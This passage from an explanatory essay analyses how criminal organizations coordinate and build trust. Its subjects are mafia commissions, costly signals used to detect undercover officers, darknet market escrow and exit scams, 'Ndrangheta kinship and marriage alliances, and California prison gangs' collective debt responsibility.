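Catino (2014), in *How do mafias organize?*, compared Cosa Nostra and the 'Ndrangheta, which have had coordinating bodies above their families, with the camorra around Naples, whose clans have been much less coordinated. He found that mafias with higher coordination committed fewer "ordinary" murders but assassinated more politicians, magistrates and other officials. The second finding seems to contradict Thompson's view that councils exist to avoid attention, but a council with the power to forbid attacks on the state can also order them. In 1935 the American Mafia killed the bootlegger Dutch Schultz because he was planning to murder the prosecutor Thomas Dewey. Under Riina, the Sicilian commission approved the murders of the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino in 1992.

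The councils probably did not cause the whole difference. Thompson cites a count from Catino's work of at least 231 officials and other prominent people killed by Sicilian mafiosi since the second half of the nineteenth century, but the commission did not exist for most of that period. The Sicilian Mafia's bloodiest war also broke out while the commission was operating. Calabria offers better evidence because the same clans fought less after 1991 than before. Even there, a war that had killed 700 people might have been about to end anyway, and La Provincia may have been a result of the peace rather than its cause.

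In a separate analysis of mafia killings since the late nineteenth century, Catino and Moro argue that coordination gives a mafia the capacity to challenge the state, but that its decision to do so also depends on whether the government represses or appeases it. Scholars also disagree about whether the camorra belongs in the comparison. Reuter and Paoli (2020) do not count it as a mafia. If they are right, its clans may be more violent for reasons unrelated to the lack of a council, and this is hard to rule out with only three organizations to compare. It seems safe to say only that a council makes it easier to stop a feud when most of its members want to.

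### Palermo after Riina

Police arrested Riina in January 1993, and he died in custody in November 2017. In 2018, Palermo's bosses met in Baida, on the edge of the city, to revive the provincial commission. Lo Verso (2026), in *Stangata per i boss di Pagliarelli e Porta Nuova*, reports that Settimo Mineo of the Pagliarelli district presided, and that bosses from Porta Nuova, Villabate, Ciaculli, Passo di Rigano and San Lorenzo attended. The carabinieri, Italy's military police, broke up the new commission before the end of the year. In July 2026 an appeal court upheld Mineo's 21-year sentence.

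A council can prevent wars only if its members talk to one another, but a meeting gives the police evidence against all of them at once. Arrests have continued. *Mafia, stangata a Porta Nuova* (Lo Verso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a court convicted more than 60 people in the Porta Nuova branch of a case that began the year before with a raid on 181 suspects.

The arrests have not ended attempts to rebuild the commission, popularly called the *cupola*, or dome. Comunicalo's *Presentato il bilancio annuale della commissione Antimafia dell’Ars* (2026) reports a warning from the Sicilian parliament's anti-mafia committee that old bosses coming out of prison are trying to do so. According to TrapaniOggi's *Mafia, l’allarme della Dia* (2026), Italy's anti-mafia police agency, the DIA, found in its report on the second half of 2025 that released bosses in Palermo return to their old positions,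 which they have often kept while in prison. Loria (2026), in *Cosa nostra, la DIA*, adds that the agency sees no stable leadership that all the families accept, but does see closer coordination among the Palermo districts. The districts seem to be doing some of the commission's work without having restored it.

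## How do criminals find out whom they can trust?

Mafia bosses who sit on a council together already know that the others are criminals, but a burglar looking for someone to buy stolen jewellery has to find out who would deal with him. In *Codes of the Underworld* (Princeton University Press, 2009), Gambetta describes two problems that make this hard. A criminal must show other criminals what he is while hiding it from the police. He must also tell real partners from the undercover officers, informers and cheats who pose as them.

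Code words help criminals hide what they are discussing. Ferlito (2023), in *Mafia as a Spontaneous Order*, recalls that the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa reportedly told Frank Sheeran when they first spoke, "I heard you paint houses". Sheeran replied that he did his own carpentry too. By Sheeran's account, "paint" meant blood and "carpentry" meant getting rid of bodies, but an eavesdropper would have thought they were discussing home repairs.

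Threats can be just as discreet. In Social Science Space's *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (2021), Gambetta describes a Canadian researcher who announced plans to study the mafia. Someone broke into his car and stole his dirty laundry. A few days later it came back washed and ironed, with a note that read "Goodbye".

A code doesn't prove much about the person using it, though. *Criminal ISO other criminals*, a blog post that quotes Gambetta's book, includes a professional thief's warning that some people in the underworld are informers and that some outsiders learn the language.

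### A test that an impostor cannot afford

A criminal therefore looks for a costly signal, an act that shows a quality because someone who lacks the quality would find the act too costly. Write b for the benefit of being accepted, g for what the act costs a genuine criminal, and i for what it costs an impostor. The act is informative when

g < b < i.

Suppose a gang asks a newcomer to join an armed robbery. A real robber values acceptance at $100,000 and puts the risk of injury and prison at $30,000, so he agrees. An undercover officer may value acceptance just as highly, because it would let him build his case. But the robbery could end his career, wreck the prosecution and lead to charges against him, and he would give up $400,000 to avoid that. He therefore refuses, and the gang learns that he is an undercover officer.

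If the gang asks only for a small theft, an undercover officer's superiors may approve it, which might lower his cost to $20,000 and let him pass along with everyone else. If the gang asks for a murder, the cost may exceed $100,000 even for the robber, and the gang gets no recruits. France gives undercover agents only limited immunity for crimes they commit in their role, while American agents have more protection, so the same test might expose a French officer and miss an American one. The test also doesn't catch an informer who robs people for a living.

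Screening out cheats requires a different test. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, model a trader who cannot tell whether a partner means to stay or to cheat once and leave. With the payoffs used earlier (3 per round for an honest deal, 5 for cheating, 1 for no deal) and a discount factor of 0.9, an honest partner expects 30 from being trusted, which is 29 more than he gets without a deal. A cheat gains only 4. Any entry cost between 4 and 29 will therefore deter the cheat but not the honest partner. An expensive gift or a large deposit can thus be reassuring even if the recipient has no use for it.

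Such tests are worthwhile only when suspicion is high. If the trader would gain 30 from an honest partner and lose 50 to a dishonest one, he should deal when he is more than 62.5% sure that the partner is honest. Above that level he would deal without a test, so testing wastes money. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland, giving people a chance to signal did not raise the overall level of trust, and under some conditions it reduced it. Przepiorka and Diekmann think this was because many players who could have gained by cheating were honest anyway. Criminals, who expect less of one another, probably have more use for signals than students do.

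The word "costly" can mislead here. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that biologists have long misread their own models of animal signals. In their account, signals stay honest because deception is costly, and honest signallers need not lose much. Likewise, g can be zero in the inequality above.

### Prison records, tattoos and bad workers

Time in prison is a good example of a signal that a genuine criminal can send with no extra effort. He has already served his sentence and only has to mention it, whereas an undercover officer would have to spend years in a cell or obtain a false record. According to Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010) of Gambetta's book, many criminal organizations require recruits to have served time, which other people can check. Since the police could forge the paperwork, a former cellmate is a better reference than a document.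 Criminals also meet in prison, and some gangs recruit there.

Outside prison, criminals can meet in places that law-abiding people avoid. Someone who spends his evenings in a dangerous bar is more likely to be a criminal than someone in a hotel lobby. He doesn't have to advertise that he is a criminal, but an undercover officer can sit in the same bar.

A facial tattoo is hard to imitate. Reason's *Reading People's Faces* explains that it signals that the wearer expects to spend most of his life in prison or among people who trust those who have been there. He gives up most lawful jobs, which matters little to someone who never wanted one but a great deal to an undercover officer who hopes to return to ordinary life. In Soviet prisons, where tattoos could show a thief's rank and record, inmates further discouraged lying by forcibly removing unearned tattoos. Police can also recognize facial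 tattoos, so they suit criminals who no longer try to hide what they are.

Prisoners who have no violent reputation may have to earn one by fighting. Gambetta predicted that they would therefore fight more, and the review reports that younger inmates do. This is weak support, since young men fight more everywhere. He also found that women in prison become at least as violent as men, although they are less violent outside and fewer of them have convictions for violence. That is harder to explain by temperament, and it fits the idea that people fight when nobody yet knows how violent they can be.

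Incompetence can also make a person trustworthy. A henchman who is good at nothing else would lose his only way to earn a living if he betrayed his boss, whereas a talented one could leave. *The LL game* (Gambetta and Origgi, 2012) describes something similar in Italian institutions, where people promise each other high-quality work, deliver low-quality work and resent anyone who does better. The drawback for the boss is that work is done badly. A clever man can also pretend to be incompetent, though he would have to do so for years and turn down better-paid offers in the meantime.

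How carefully a gang should check newcomers depends on how many of them are impostors, which depends on how carefully it checks. Suppose a check that always works costs $1,000 and an undetected informer would cost the gang $50,000. Checking is worth the money once more than one newcomer in fifty is an informer. If there are fewer, the gang gets careless and the police have reason to send more. If there are more, the gang checks everyone and the police stop sending informers. The share should settle at around one in fifty, or one in a hundred if an informer would do twice the damage. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) uses a formal model to reach the same general conclusion, that the number of impostors depends on how much their targets care about catching them. This also means that a gang with very few informers has to keep checking, because the police would have reason to send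 more if it stopped.

Most gangs prefer to rely on introductions. In the American Mafia, a member who introduced an outsider as "a friend of mine" was vouching for him, while "a friend of ours" meant another member. If the outsider turned out to be an informer, the member who had vouched for him could be killed. That risk gives the others a reason to trust a newcomer who has not proved himself, as long as his sponsor is a good judge of character.

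### Giving a partner evidence against oneself

Someone with no sponsor can still make himself trustworthy by making himself vulnerable. Schelling's kidnap victim did this by confessing a ruinous secret to his captor. *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) examines when the method works. If someone cheats after giving his partner compromising information, the partner sends it to the police, who punish the cheat for free without ever learning that they are enforcing a criminal agreement. Neither side has to use violence or depend on a mafioso. The method can even support a deal between people who will never meet again.

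A criminal's threat to give the police evidence against his partner works only if the police reliably punish reported crimes but seldom discover crimes on their own. The threat is empty if they never act on tips, and it is weaker if they would probably find the evidence anyway, because the partner then has less to lose from being reported.

Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the idea with 186 students in Bologna, who played a game for money. Two players each decided whether to join a venture. If either stayed out, both received €4.50. If both joined, a coin toss decided who held the loot. The holder could share it, giving each player €6.50, or run off with it, receiving €8.50 while the other player lost €1. A player who expects every holder to run off should stay out, because joining then pays only €3.75 on average.

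After eight rounds, the experimenters labelled the 94 players who had chosen to run off at least three times "hawks" and the rest "doves". In some later rounds, a player who knew that his partner was a hawk could pay 50 cents to fine him €4. The fine reduced the value of running off from €8.50 to €4.50, less than a hawk got by sharing. When two hawks were partners, each could also choose to fine the other only if the other fined him.

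When the computer revealed everyone's label, hawks cooperated with each other more if fines were possible. In another version, players could choose whether to reveal their labels. Pairs of hawks who both revealed theirs cooperated about as often as pairs of doves. But hawks were less willing to reveal their labels when doing so exposed them to a fine, and only a few did. Those few may have been unusually shrewd or cooperative, so the version in which the computer revealed the labels provides better evidence, though the effect was smaller. The threat of a fine also depends on anger, because a purely selfish player would not spend even 50 cents to punish someone he will never meet again.

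Criminals can trust each other most safely when each holds compromising information about the other and both have much to lose. Chinese businessmen have formed bonds by visiting prostitutes together, which is illegal and might reach their wives. When only one side holds such information, it can blackmail the other. Some criminal groups nonetheless demand a confession or a crime from recruits without giving them compromising information in return, and a recruit will accept this only if membership is worth a lot to him. In the RCMP's *A matter of mistrust*, the criminologist Paolo Campana describes shared knowledge of violence as a hostage, meaning compromising information that helps secure trust, and the phone records of two mafia groups support his view.

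Even a balanced exchange of compromising material is hard to start, because nobody wants to confess first. It is also hard to end, because a partner who returns a video, unlike a kidnapper who returns a hostage, may have kept a copy. Hübert and Little (2021), in *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, add that the material may leak by accident, and that an organization known to collect it may harm its members' reputations even if nothing leaks.

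An arrest can destroy this balance. Suppose two smugglers each hold evidence that would send the other to prison for ten years. While both are free, each has good reason to stay quiet. If the police then catch one of them for the same smuggling and offer him three years in return for testimony, testifying would spare him seven years in prison, and he no longer has reason to fear his partner's evidence. His partner may foresee this and go to the police first. Campana recommends plea bargains partly because they reduce the value of the information that criminals hold over one another.

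Compromising information is also useless against someone the police cannot reach. Cocaine traffickers have used hostages instead. Giacomo Lauro, a Calabrian mafioso who testified for the state, said in 1992 that Colombian suppliers sent family members to Europe, whose lives guaranteed the suppliers' promises, and that the Calabrians sent hostages to Colombia.

### How Pistone and the ANOM phones got through

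Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent, spent six years undercover among New York mafiosi, mostly in the Bonanno family, posing as a jewel thief named Donnie Brasco. He later wrote that everybody on the street was suspicious of everybody else "until you prove yourself". He proved himself slowly, by being seen around, bringing in money and not asking too many questions. A Bonanno soldier, Benjamin Ruggiero, vouched for him, and then a captain, Dominick Napolitano, came to rely on him.

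In 1981 Napolitano wanted Joseph Pistone, an undercover FBI agent, to kill a rival, which would have helped Pistone become a member of the Mafia. No FBI agent could do that, and the bureau ended the operation that July. The order to kill was an excellent test, but it came after Pistone had collected years of evidence, which helped convict more than a hundred people. Napolitano's associates shot him that August for letting an agent in.

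The Bonannos' main error seems to have been assuming that no police force would pay an agent to live as a thief for years. This was a reasonable guess, because the FBI had rarely attempted such long operations before. Ruggiero's sponsorship may have made things worse, since every member who accepted Pistone gave the next one less reason to check.

The FBI exploited introductions on a much larger scale with the ANOM phones. In 2018 it shut down Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. A developer working on a rival brand, ANOM, then offered it to the bureau in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian police had the phones altered to secretly send the authorities a readable copy of every message. The first phones went to distributors whom Australian criminals already trusted. Buyers had to know someone who could supply a phone, so the network seemed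 closed to outsiders. A well-known drug trafficker recommended the phones to his associates without knowing who ran the system.

By June 2021, when the police revealed the operation, about 12,000 ANOM phones had gone to users in more than 100 countries, and police had made more than 800 arrests. Users were mostly right that the others were criminals, and they discussed drug shipments openly because they thought only other criminals could read the messages. But their introductions did not cover the company that made the phone. Few users could have inspected its software, and a recommendation from a trafficker who had never inspected it either was no evidence that the company could be trusted.

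### Trust among strangers online

Buyers and sellers on a darknet market such as Incognito, which people can reach only with software that hides their identity, have no sponsors or shared prison history. A buyer has to give the seller a delivery address, often his home, but he doesn't know where the seller lives, so he can't threaten violence against a seller who cheats him. Most of these markets rely on ratings and escrow, the service that Incognito's "bank" provided.

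Ratings give sellers a reason to deal honestly even with one-time buyers, whose complaints can drive away other customers. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, studied completed sales on a darknet drug market and found that better-rated sellers sold more and could charge higher prices. A seller with a good rating therefore has something to lose by cheating. But a seller who plans to retire can use his rating to attract a last round of orders, then send nothing and disappear.

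Most buyers on darknet drug markets seem to get what they pay for. Nicolas Christin's 2013 study of Silk Road, the first large one, found that about 98% of ratings were positive. But sellers can inflate their ratings by buying from themselves, and buyers may not know what is in the parcels they rate. Laboratory tests are more informative. Energy Control, a Spanish drug-testing service, analysed 219 samples from darknet buyers and found the advertised drug in 91% of them. People who send drugs to a laboratory are probably more careful than most, so other buyers may fare worse.

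Escrow protects the buyer, but Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* of a book about fraud explains that it was optional on Silk Road. Sellers who accepted it had to wait for their money while the value of bitcoin moved, and they often charged more. Suppose a parcel is worth $150 to a buyer and costs $100 without escrow or $110 with it. Escrow is worth the extra $10 only if he thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that the seller will send nothing. Buyers who trusted a seller's ratings often did without escrow.

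If the two sides disagree, a member of the site's staff decides who gets the money. He can read their messages and records, but he can't tell whether a parcel arrived. A buyer with a long history of honest purchases will usually do better in these disputes than a newcomer, so buyers also have reputations to protect.

Trust on a darknet market depends on the operator, who can take the money in escrow and close the site. Users call this an exit scam, and Incognito's owner carried one out in 2024. A site can reduce this risk by requiring two of three digital keys to release a payment, with the buyer, the seller and the site holding one each. The operator then can't take the money alone, though he could still conspire with a seller. Many users find this system awkward and deposit their money with the site instead.

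Abacus Market, then the largest darknet market serving Western customers, went offline in July 2025, and the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs judged the closure a probable exit scam. Weeks earlier, European police had shut down a large competitor, Archetyp, and many of its users had moved to Abacus. The new users gave Abacus's operators more money to steal and made the market a more likely target for the police. Both gave the operators reason to leave early, so the closure of Archetyp may have encouraged them to rob their customers.

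Operators who disappear with users' money still risk prison. Empire Market vanished in August 2020, and users suspected its operators of stealing their money. Paganini (2026), in *US Sentences Empire Market Co-Creator Over $430 Million Criminal Marketplace*, reports that one of its founders received a 40-year sentence six years after the site closed. Users often cannot tell theft by the operator from bad luck. In November 2026, Plisio, a cryptocurrency payment service rather than a drug market, froze all deposits and withdrawals after what it called a hacking attack, then went offline. Sobiraj (2026), in *Plisio.net*, reports that people around the company suspect an exit scam, but nobody has proved it.

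The largest recent markets have operated on the messaging service Telegram. Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace founded in 2022, served online swindlers and money launderers, who needed protection from one another. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the marketplace had processed at least $24 billion by September 2026, when the United States imposed sanctions on it, seized $52.8 million from connected accounts and obtained a warrant for its channels. The $24 billion is more than 200 times Incognito's sales. So an illegal market can grow very large without violence between its traders, at least while governments and the company that hosts it leave it alone.

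Closing big criminal markets has scattered their customers. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) summarizes a study by the security firm Rapid7, which found fraudsters buying from small specialist shops, on Telegram and directly from one another. One shop, Xleet, sells access to hacked email accounts and often proves that it has an account by sending a message to that account's own address. A seller without access would find this hard to fake, but the buyer still can't tell whether Xleet will sell the same account to others.

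## Why does the 'Ndrangheta recruit from families?

The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the toe of Italy, recruits people its members have known since birth. This mostly avoids the problem faced by a fraudster selling on Telegram, who has to prove himself to strangers. Paoli (1994) traces the group's name to a Greek word for a brave man, and notes that until a few decades ago most people in the province of Reggio Calabria used the name to mean heroism and virtue.

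The 'Ndrangheta's basic unit is the *'ndrina*, a clan of blood relatives under a patriarch. Catino, Aziani and Rocchi (2026) explain in *Marrying for power* that members' sons count as "young men of honour" from birth, although a ceremony formally admits them later. No other mafia recruits mainly through kinship.

### What makes a relative a safer partner

Relatives know each other well. A boss who has watched his nephew for twenty years knows whether he drinks, talks too much or panics. The police also can't pass off an undercover officer as his nephew. This knowledge helps the boss choose partners, but it doesn't remove a partner's temptation to cheat.

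Shared income does reduce the temptation. Take the payoffs used earlier (3 for an honest deal, 5 for cheating, 1 if both cheat), and suppose that the victim of a cheat gets nothing. Now let the partners be brothers, each of whom values the other's income half as much as his own. Keeping the deal is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to each brother, cheating is worth 5, and a broken deal is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The minimum discount factor falls from 0.5 to

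(5 − 4.5) / (5 − 1.5) ≈ 0.14.

Two brothers could therefore keep their deal with a discount factor of 0.45, which was too low for the unrelated partners in the earlier example.

Affection works in the same way, but it also makes punishment harder. A boss who would have a stranger shot for stealing may forgive his son, and a son who knows this has less to fear.

Testifying against relatives is more painful than testifying against business partners. When Emanuele Mancuso, who came from one of the most powerful clans, began cooperating with the authorities, his mother and the mother of his newborn child used the baby to pressure him. An aunt told him that his mother was unwell because she no longer had a son.

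A clan can also take revenge on a traitor's relatives, whether or not he is related to anyone in the clan. Campana pointed out in his article for the RCMP, Canada's federal police, that a group can easily find a member's relatives if it already knows them. Recruiting locally therefore gives a clan some of the same hold over members who aren't kin. But this threat can fail. During the Sicilian war of the early 1980s, killers murdered eight of Tommaso Buscetta's relatives, including two sons and a brother, although none of them had a role in the Mafia. Buscetta testified anyway, and more of his relatives were then killed. Killing a man's relatives weakens the threat because he has fewer left to protect by staying silent.

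### Marriages between clans

Clans arrange marriages with each other because blood ties within an *'ndrina* don't help when two clans make a deal. The couple's children are related to both sides, which gives each clan some stake in the other's safety. Marriages can also settle quarrels or open up new business. In 2014 the parents of a thirteen-year-old girl from the Coluccio family forced her into an engagement with a member of the Commisso family because they wanted access to the Commissos' drug trade.

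Catino and his colleagues reconstructed such marriages from family trees in court files and about 50,000 pages of documents from 40 investigations, which they chose at random from 192. They excluded marriages within a clan and clans with no marriage link to the main network, leaving 906 marriages connecting 623 clans. Because some pairs of clans had intermarried more than once, these marriages formed 770 separate alliances.

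An investigative television programme listed seventeen of these clans among the most powerful. On average, each had marriage ties to seven or eight other clans, compared with two or three for the rest. Catino, Rocchi and Vittucci Marzetti (2022), in *The network of interfamily marriages in 'Ndrangheta*, found several clusters, each built around well-connected families, so the powerful clans did not form a single ruling bloc.

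The researchers then deleted alliances in a computer simulation to see how quickly the network would break up. Deleting half of the alliances between less powerful clans reduced the number of clan pairs still connected, directly or through other clans, by 40%. Deleting half of those involving a powerful clan reduced it by only 15%. Alliances between less powerful clans are much more numerous, but deleting them also disconnected more pairs when the researchers deleted equal numbers of each kind. A powerful clan usually has several routes to any other clan, while a marriage between two less powerful clans may be the only link between distant parts of the network.

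Catino and colleagues suggest that the authorities could do more damage by targeting the alliances between small clans. How they would do this is unclear, since police can't dissolve marriages, and children remain related to both families even if their father is arrested. A chain of marriages also doesn't prove that the clans at either end cooperate. Court files overrepresent clans that prosecutors have pursued, and the network combines marriages that took place decades apart as if they all existed at the same time.

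Powerful clans seem to send brides to other clans as well as receive them. Incoming brides accounted for 56% of their marriages with other clans, compared with 44% for the remaining clans, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Powerful clans' marriage strategies also vary. A quarter of the Barbaro clan's marriages were between its own members, while none of the Papalia clan's known marriages were. Marrying within the clan keeps property and secrets inside it but gains no allies.

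### Do relatives inform less often?

If kinship deters betrayal, the 'Ndrangheta should have few collaborators of justice, the Italian term for members of a criminal group who testify against it in return for protection or a lighter sentence. According to Catino and his colleagues, it has the fewest of any Italian mafia. Small size doesn't explain this, since estimates long used by the FBI give the 'Ndrangheta roughly 6,000 members and the camorra about 7,000.

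The ranking is easier to establish than the rates, which depend on who counts as a member. If 150 out of 6,000 people testified, the rate would be 2.5%. But if 2,000 of the 6,000 were sons counted because of their surname who knew nothing useful, the rate among the others would be 3.75%. The camorra is even harder to compare because Reuter and Paoli don't regard it as a single mafia. Some of its collaborators may have belonged to short-lived gangs that had little hold on them.

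Factors other than kinship could also explain why 'Ndrangheta members have cooperated with prosecutors less often than members of Cosa Nostra. Members usually start talking when they face long sentences, and for years the Italian state pursued Cosa Nostra harder than the 'Ndrangheta, especially after the murders of Falcone and Borsellino. Riina's war also gave many defeated mafiosi reason to seek the state's protection. A member who knows little beyond his own *'ndrina* has less to offer a prosecutor than someone who knows several Mafia families. A better test of kinship's effect would compare 'Ndrangheta members who face similar charges but have different numbers of relatives in their clan.

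### Kinship against shared violence

Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, compared two bonds that might keep partners honest, kinship and compromising information. They used police wiretaps of a camorra clan based about 50 kilometres north of Naples and a Russian mafia group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s. The recordings covered about 1,400 contacts among 51 members of the clan and 295 among 22 members of the Russian group.

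The two researchers measured cooperation by how often each pair of members was in contact. They also recorded whether the pair discussed running the group, acquiring resources, protection or investments. They then tested whether pairs were in contact more often if the members were related, or if they had shared information about violent acts.

Washington Monthly's *How violence is a source of trust* (2013) quotes the main results on kinship and shared information about violence. In the Neapolitan clan, two members were in contact more often if both were close relatives of the boss. More distant kinship appeared to play a role in the Russian group. But shared information about violence had a larger effect than kinship in both groups, and it also predicted cooperation on tasks where violence was useless or harmful, such as laundering money in a new place. The Neapolitan boss seems to have understood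 this, since he made every gunman in a murder fire at least one shot so that each could incriminate the others.

People may discuss murders only with partners they already trust, so it is unclear whether the trust or the shared secrets came first. The measure could also understate the importance of kinship, because brothers who see each other every day have less need to phone. Neither group was Calabrian, so the result doesn't show that an *'ndrina* could replace its sons with unrelated killers. A plea bargain can also weaken the hold that compromising information has over a gunman, but it can't end his attachment to his brother.

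### What it costs to rely on relatives

A boss who recruits relatives can only choose from his sons and nephews. Some will be incompetent, and a clan may have nobody who can run a company or hide money abroad. Catino and his colleagues think this limit should have held the 'Ndrangheta back, yet police forces regard it as one of the most dangerous criminal organizations in the world.

One solution is to use skilled outsiders who never become members. L'Indipendente's *Maxiprocesso Rinascita-Scott* (2025) reports that an appeal court upheld the conviction of Giancarlo Pittelli, a lawyer and former senator, for helping the 'Ndrangheta from outside, but reduced his sentence from 11 years to 7 years and 8 months. Prosecutors had argued that he could reach public officials whom Luigi Mancuso, the boss of the Mancuso clan, could not reach himself. A clan that depends on such an outsider needs some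 hold on him other than kinship.

Kinship also prolongs feuds, because every killing gives the victim's brothers and sons a reason to retaliate. A feud between two groups of families in the town of San Luca reportedly began with a carnival prank in 1991. On Christmas Day 2006, gunmen killed Maria Strangio, the wife of a leading member of one of the groups. The following August, her husband's side shot six men dead outside an Italian restaurant in Duisburg, Germany. The 'Ndrangheta's coordinating council, by then more than fifteen years old, failed to prevent the massacre, which drew the attention of police across Europe.

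The Sicilian Cosa Nostra limits the number of relatives in one Mafia family because a group of brothers could become a second centre of power and put their own interests ahead of everyone else's. The limit weakens some of the loyalty that kinship brings, but it makes it easier to discipline one man without fighting all his brothers. In the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, the blood family is the organization, so relatives' interests conflict less with those of the group. The difficulty there is getting separate clans to cooperate.

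### Rinascita-Scott and the relatives who left

On 19 December 2019, Italian police arrested 334 people in Operation Rinascita-Scott against the 'Ndrangheta in the province of Vibo Valentia. The chief prosecutor, Nicola Gratteri, said the operation had wiped out its leadership there. CalabriaNews24's *Rinascita Scott, il conto (4.217.069,67 euro) dopo il boato* compares this claim with the court outcomes. In November 2023, judges in the main trial convicted 207 of the 338 defendants and acquitted 131. Two years later, the appeal court ruled on 215 defendants, convicting 154, acquitting 50 and finding that the time limit on the charges against the other 11 had passed.

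The appeal court upheld Luigi Mancuso's 30-year sentence. But according to Gazzetta del Sud's *Processo d'Appello di Rinascita Scott. I giudici riscrivono la maxi inchiesta* (2025), it acquitted Pasquale Bonavota, the alleged 'Ndrangheta boss in the town of Sant'Onofrio, and convicted three other members of his family. So a surname can help the police find suspects, but it doesn't prove what any of them did. Gazzetta del Sud's *Rinascita Scott, cosche feroci ma non controllavano l'economia* (2025) adds that the judges considered the clans well rooted in the area but did not think the trial had proved they had infiltrated its economy.

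Some defendants had chosen a separate fast-track trial, and their cases have also taken a long time. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Rinascita Scott, Appello bis per 15 imputati* (2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors asked for sentences of up to 20 years for 15 of them in a repeat appeal.

L'Indipendente credits collaborators of justice with a key role in the convictions. One of them, Emanuele Mancuso, testified despite his relatives' efforts to stop him. Others had broken with their families before him. Giuseppina Pesce, from a powerful clan in Rosarno, began to cooperate in 2010, withdrew under pressure from her family, and then resumed. Her evidence helped convict several of her relatives. Clans use parents' attachment to their children to keep them silent, but that attachment can also lead parents to cooperate, as it did with Pesce, who wanted her children to have a different life.

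Violence against relatives can also create witnesses. Lea Garofalo had told the authorities about her own family and the family of her former partner, Carlo Cosco. He had her murdered in Milan in 2009. Their daughter, Denise, then testified against him, and he received a life sentence.

The Italian programme Liberi di scegliere ("free to choose") tries to help children leave before they have to make such a choice. Roberto Di Bella started it around 2012, when he was head of the juvenile court in Reggio Calabria, after trying the sons and younger brothers of men he had dealt with years earlier. If judges find that life in a mafia household is harming a child, they can restrict the parents' authority and send the child to live in another part of Italy. Some mothers have asked to leave with their children. The programme can help them even if they have no evidence to offer and therefore don't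 qualify for witness protection.

A clan that loses a boy in this way loses a likely recruit, and if his mother goes too, his relatives can no longer use him to pressure her. Critics object that the state is breaking up families and may punish children for their surnames, which is why the courts must look for harm in each case. Dozens of children have taken part, but mothers who ask to leave were probably already less attached to the clan, so their success is weak evidence of how the programme would work for families that want to stay.

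## How do prison gangs make and enforce rules?

A prisoner lives among strangers he didn't choose, many of them violent, and no guard will help him collect a debt for heroin. These conditions don't make gangs inevitable, since California had prisons for about a century before it had prison gangs. In *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, a 2024 interview, the political economist David Skarbek dates the first of them to the late 1950s. Today a man entering a California prison has almost no choice but to join a racially separate group that answers to one of a few powerful gangs.

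### The convict code

Before prison gangs formed, prisoners relied on informal norms known as the convict code. They were not supposed to lie, steal, inform on other prisoners or default on a debt. A prisoner who followed the code could count on others to back him up, and one who broke it risked gossip, shunning or a beating. Nobody was in charge of enforcing the code, so each prisoner decided for himself whether to punish a violation, and he could do so only if he knew who had committed it.

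California had four prisons in 1945 and held only a few thousand prisoners in the 1940s. By 2006 it held more than 170,000, an average of 5,200 per prison, and prisoners often served their sentences in several prisons. Someone who had cheated people in one prison could start afresh in the next. Prisoners also came from more varied backgrounds and agreed less about what counted as cheating. Skarbek argues that prisoners' informal code failed for these reasons. Stabbings, killings and riots increased in the 1950s and 1960s, and prisoners formed gangs, at first to protect themselves.

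Growth in the prison population explains the gangs' later power better than their origin. The Mexican Mafia formed in 1957 and its rival, La Nuestra Familia, in the 1960s, but most of the growth came after 1981, when the men's prisons still held only about 27,000 people. A smaller, earlier rise may have been enough to break down the code, but prisoners were also getting younger and more of them used drugs, so it is hard to say how much the rise mattered.

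Comparisons with smaller prison systems support Skarbek's argument better. California's women's prisons held about 1,400 people in 1981 and 5,400 in 2015, roughly as many as the men's prisons once held. Women there form small "families" that overlap and break up easily, and they have no gangs. Temperament alone probably doesn't explain this, since Gambetta found women in prison to be at least as violent as men.

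England's prisons are small too. In 2015 the 120 prisons of England and Wales held an average of 710 people, and the largest was smaller than the smallest men's prison in California. The sociologist Coretta Phillips interviewed 110 prisoners in two English prisons and found friendships and loose groups, but nothing like a Californian gang. English prisons also tend to hold people close to home, so a newcomer often meets men who already know him, which could matter as much as the size of the prison.

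### Paying for another man's debt

In a large prison, a gang's reputation can replace the reputations of its members. Roth and Skarbek's *Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System* describes an arrangement in which each group is responsible for what its members do.

Suppose a white prisoner buys $200 of heroin on credit from a Hispanic dealer and expects to be transferred to another prison next month. He would gain by not paying, since he will never need this dealer again. If he doesn't pay, the dealer's gang takes the debt to the buyer's gang. If the buyer's gang earns $1,000 a month from trade between the two groups, it would lose far more than $200 by refusing to settle. A fight would cost it even more, because guards respond by locking everyone in their cells, which stops drug sales.

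The buyer's gang can pay the $200 itself, make him work it off, or beat him badly enough to satisfy the other side. One former prisoner told the criminologist Rebecca Trammell that he had handed over a member of his group who had run up a drug debt, because otherwise everyone would have had to fight. The buyer knows his own gang could do the same to him, so he usually pays.

A dealer can sell on credit to a buyer whose honesty he can't judge, as long as he knows which group the buyer belongs to and whether that group pays its debts. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a man about to leave prison may have a discount factor of 0.2, too low for any deal that requires 0.5. His gang will still be there next year and may have a discount factor of 0.9. Because the gang is responsible for his debts, he can get credit that he couldn't get on his own.

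Many of the gangs' customs make sense as ways of running this system. A prisoner can belong to only one group and can't leave when a debt falls due, which prevents arguments about who owes the money. The gangs keep out sex offenders and former policemen because answering for them would bring constant trouble. A leader on the yard, called a shot caller, tells newcomers the rules, and gangs question newcomers and ask contacts in other prisons about them. Prisoners can tell a stranger's group at a glance by his race, which may be why they separate by race more strictly now than in the 1940s.

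Prison officials also contributed to the racial divide. Until a Supreme Court case in 2005, California routinely placed new arrivals in cells with prisoners of the same race.

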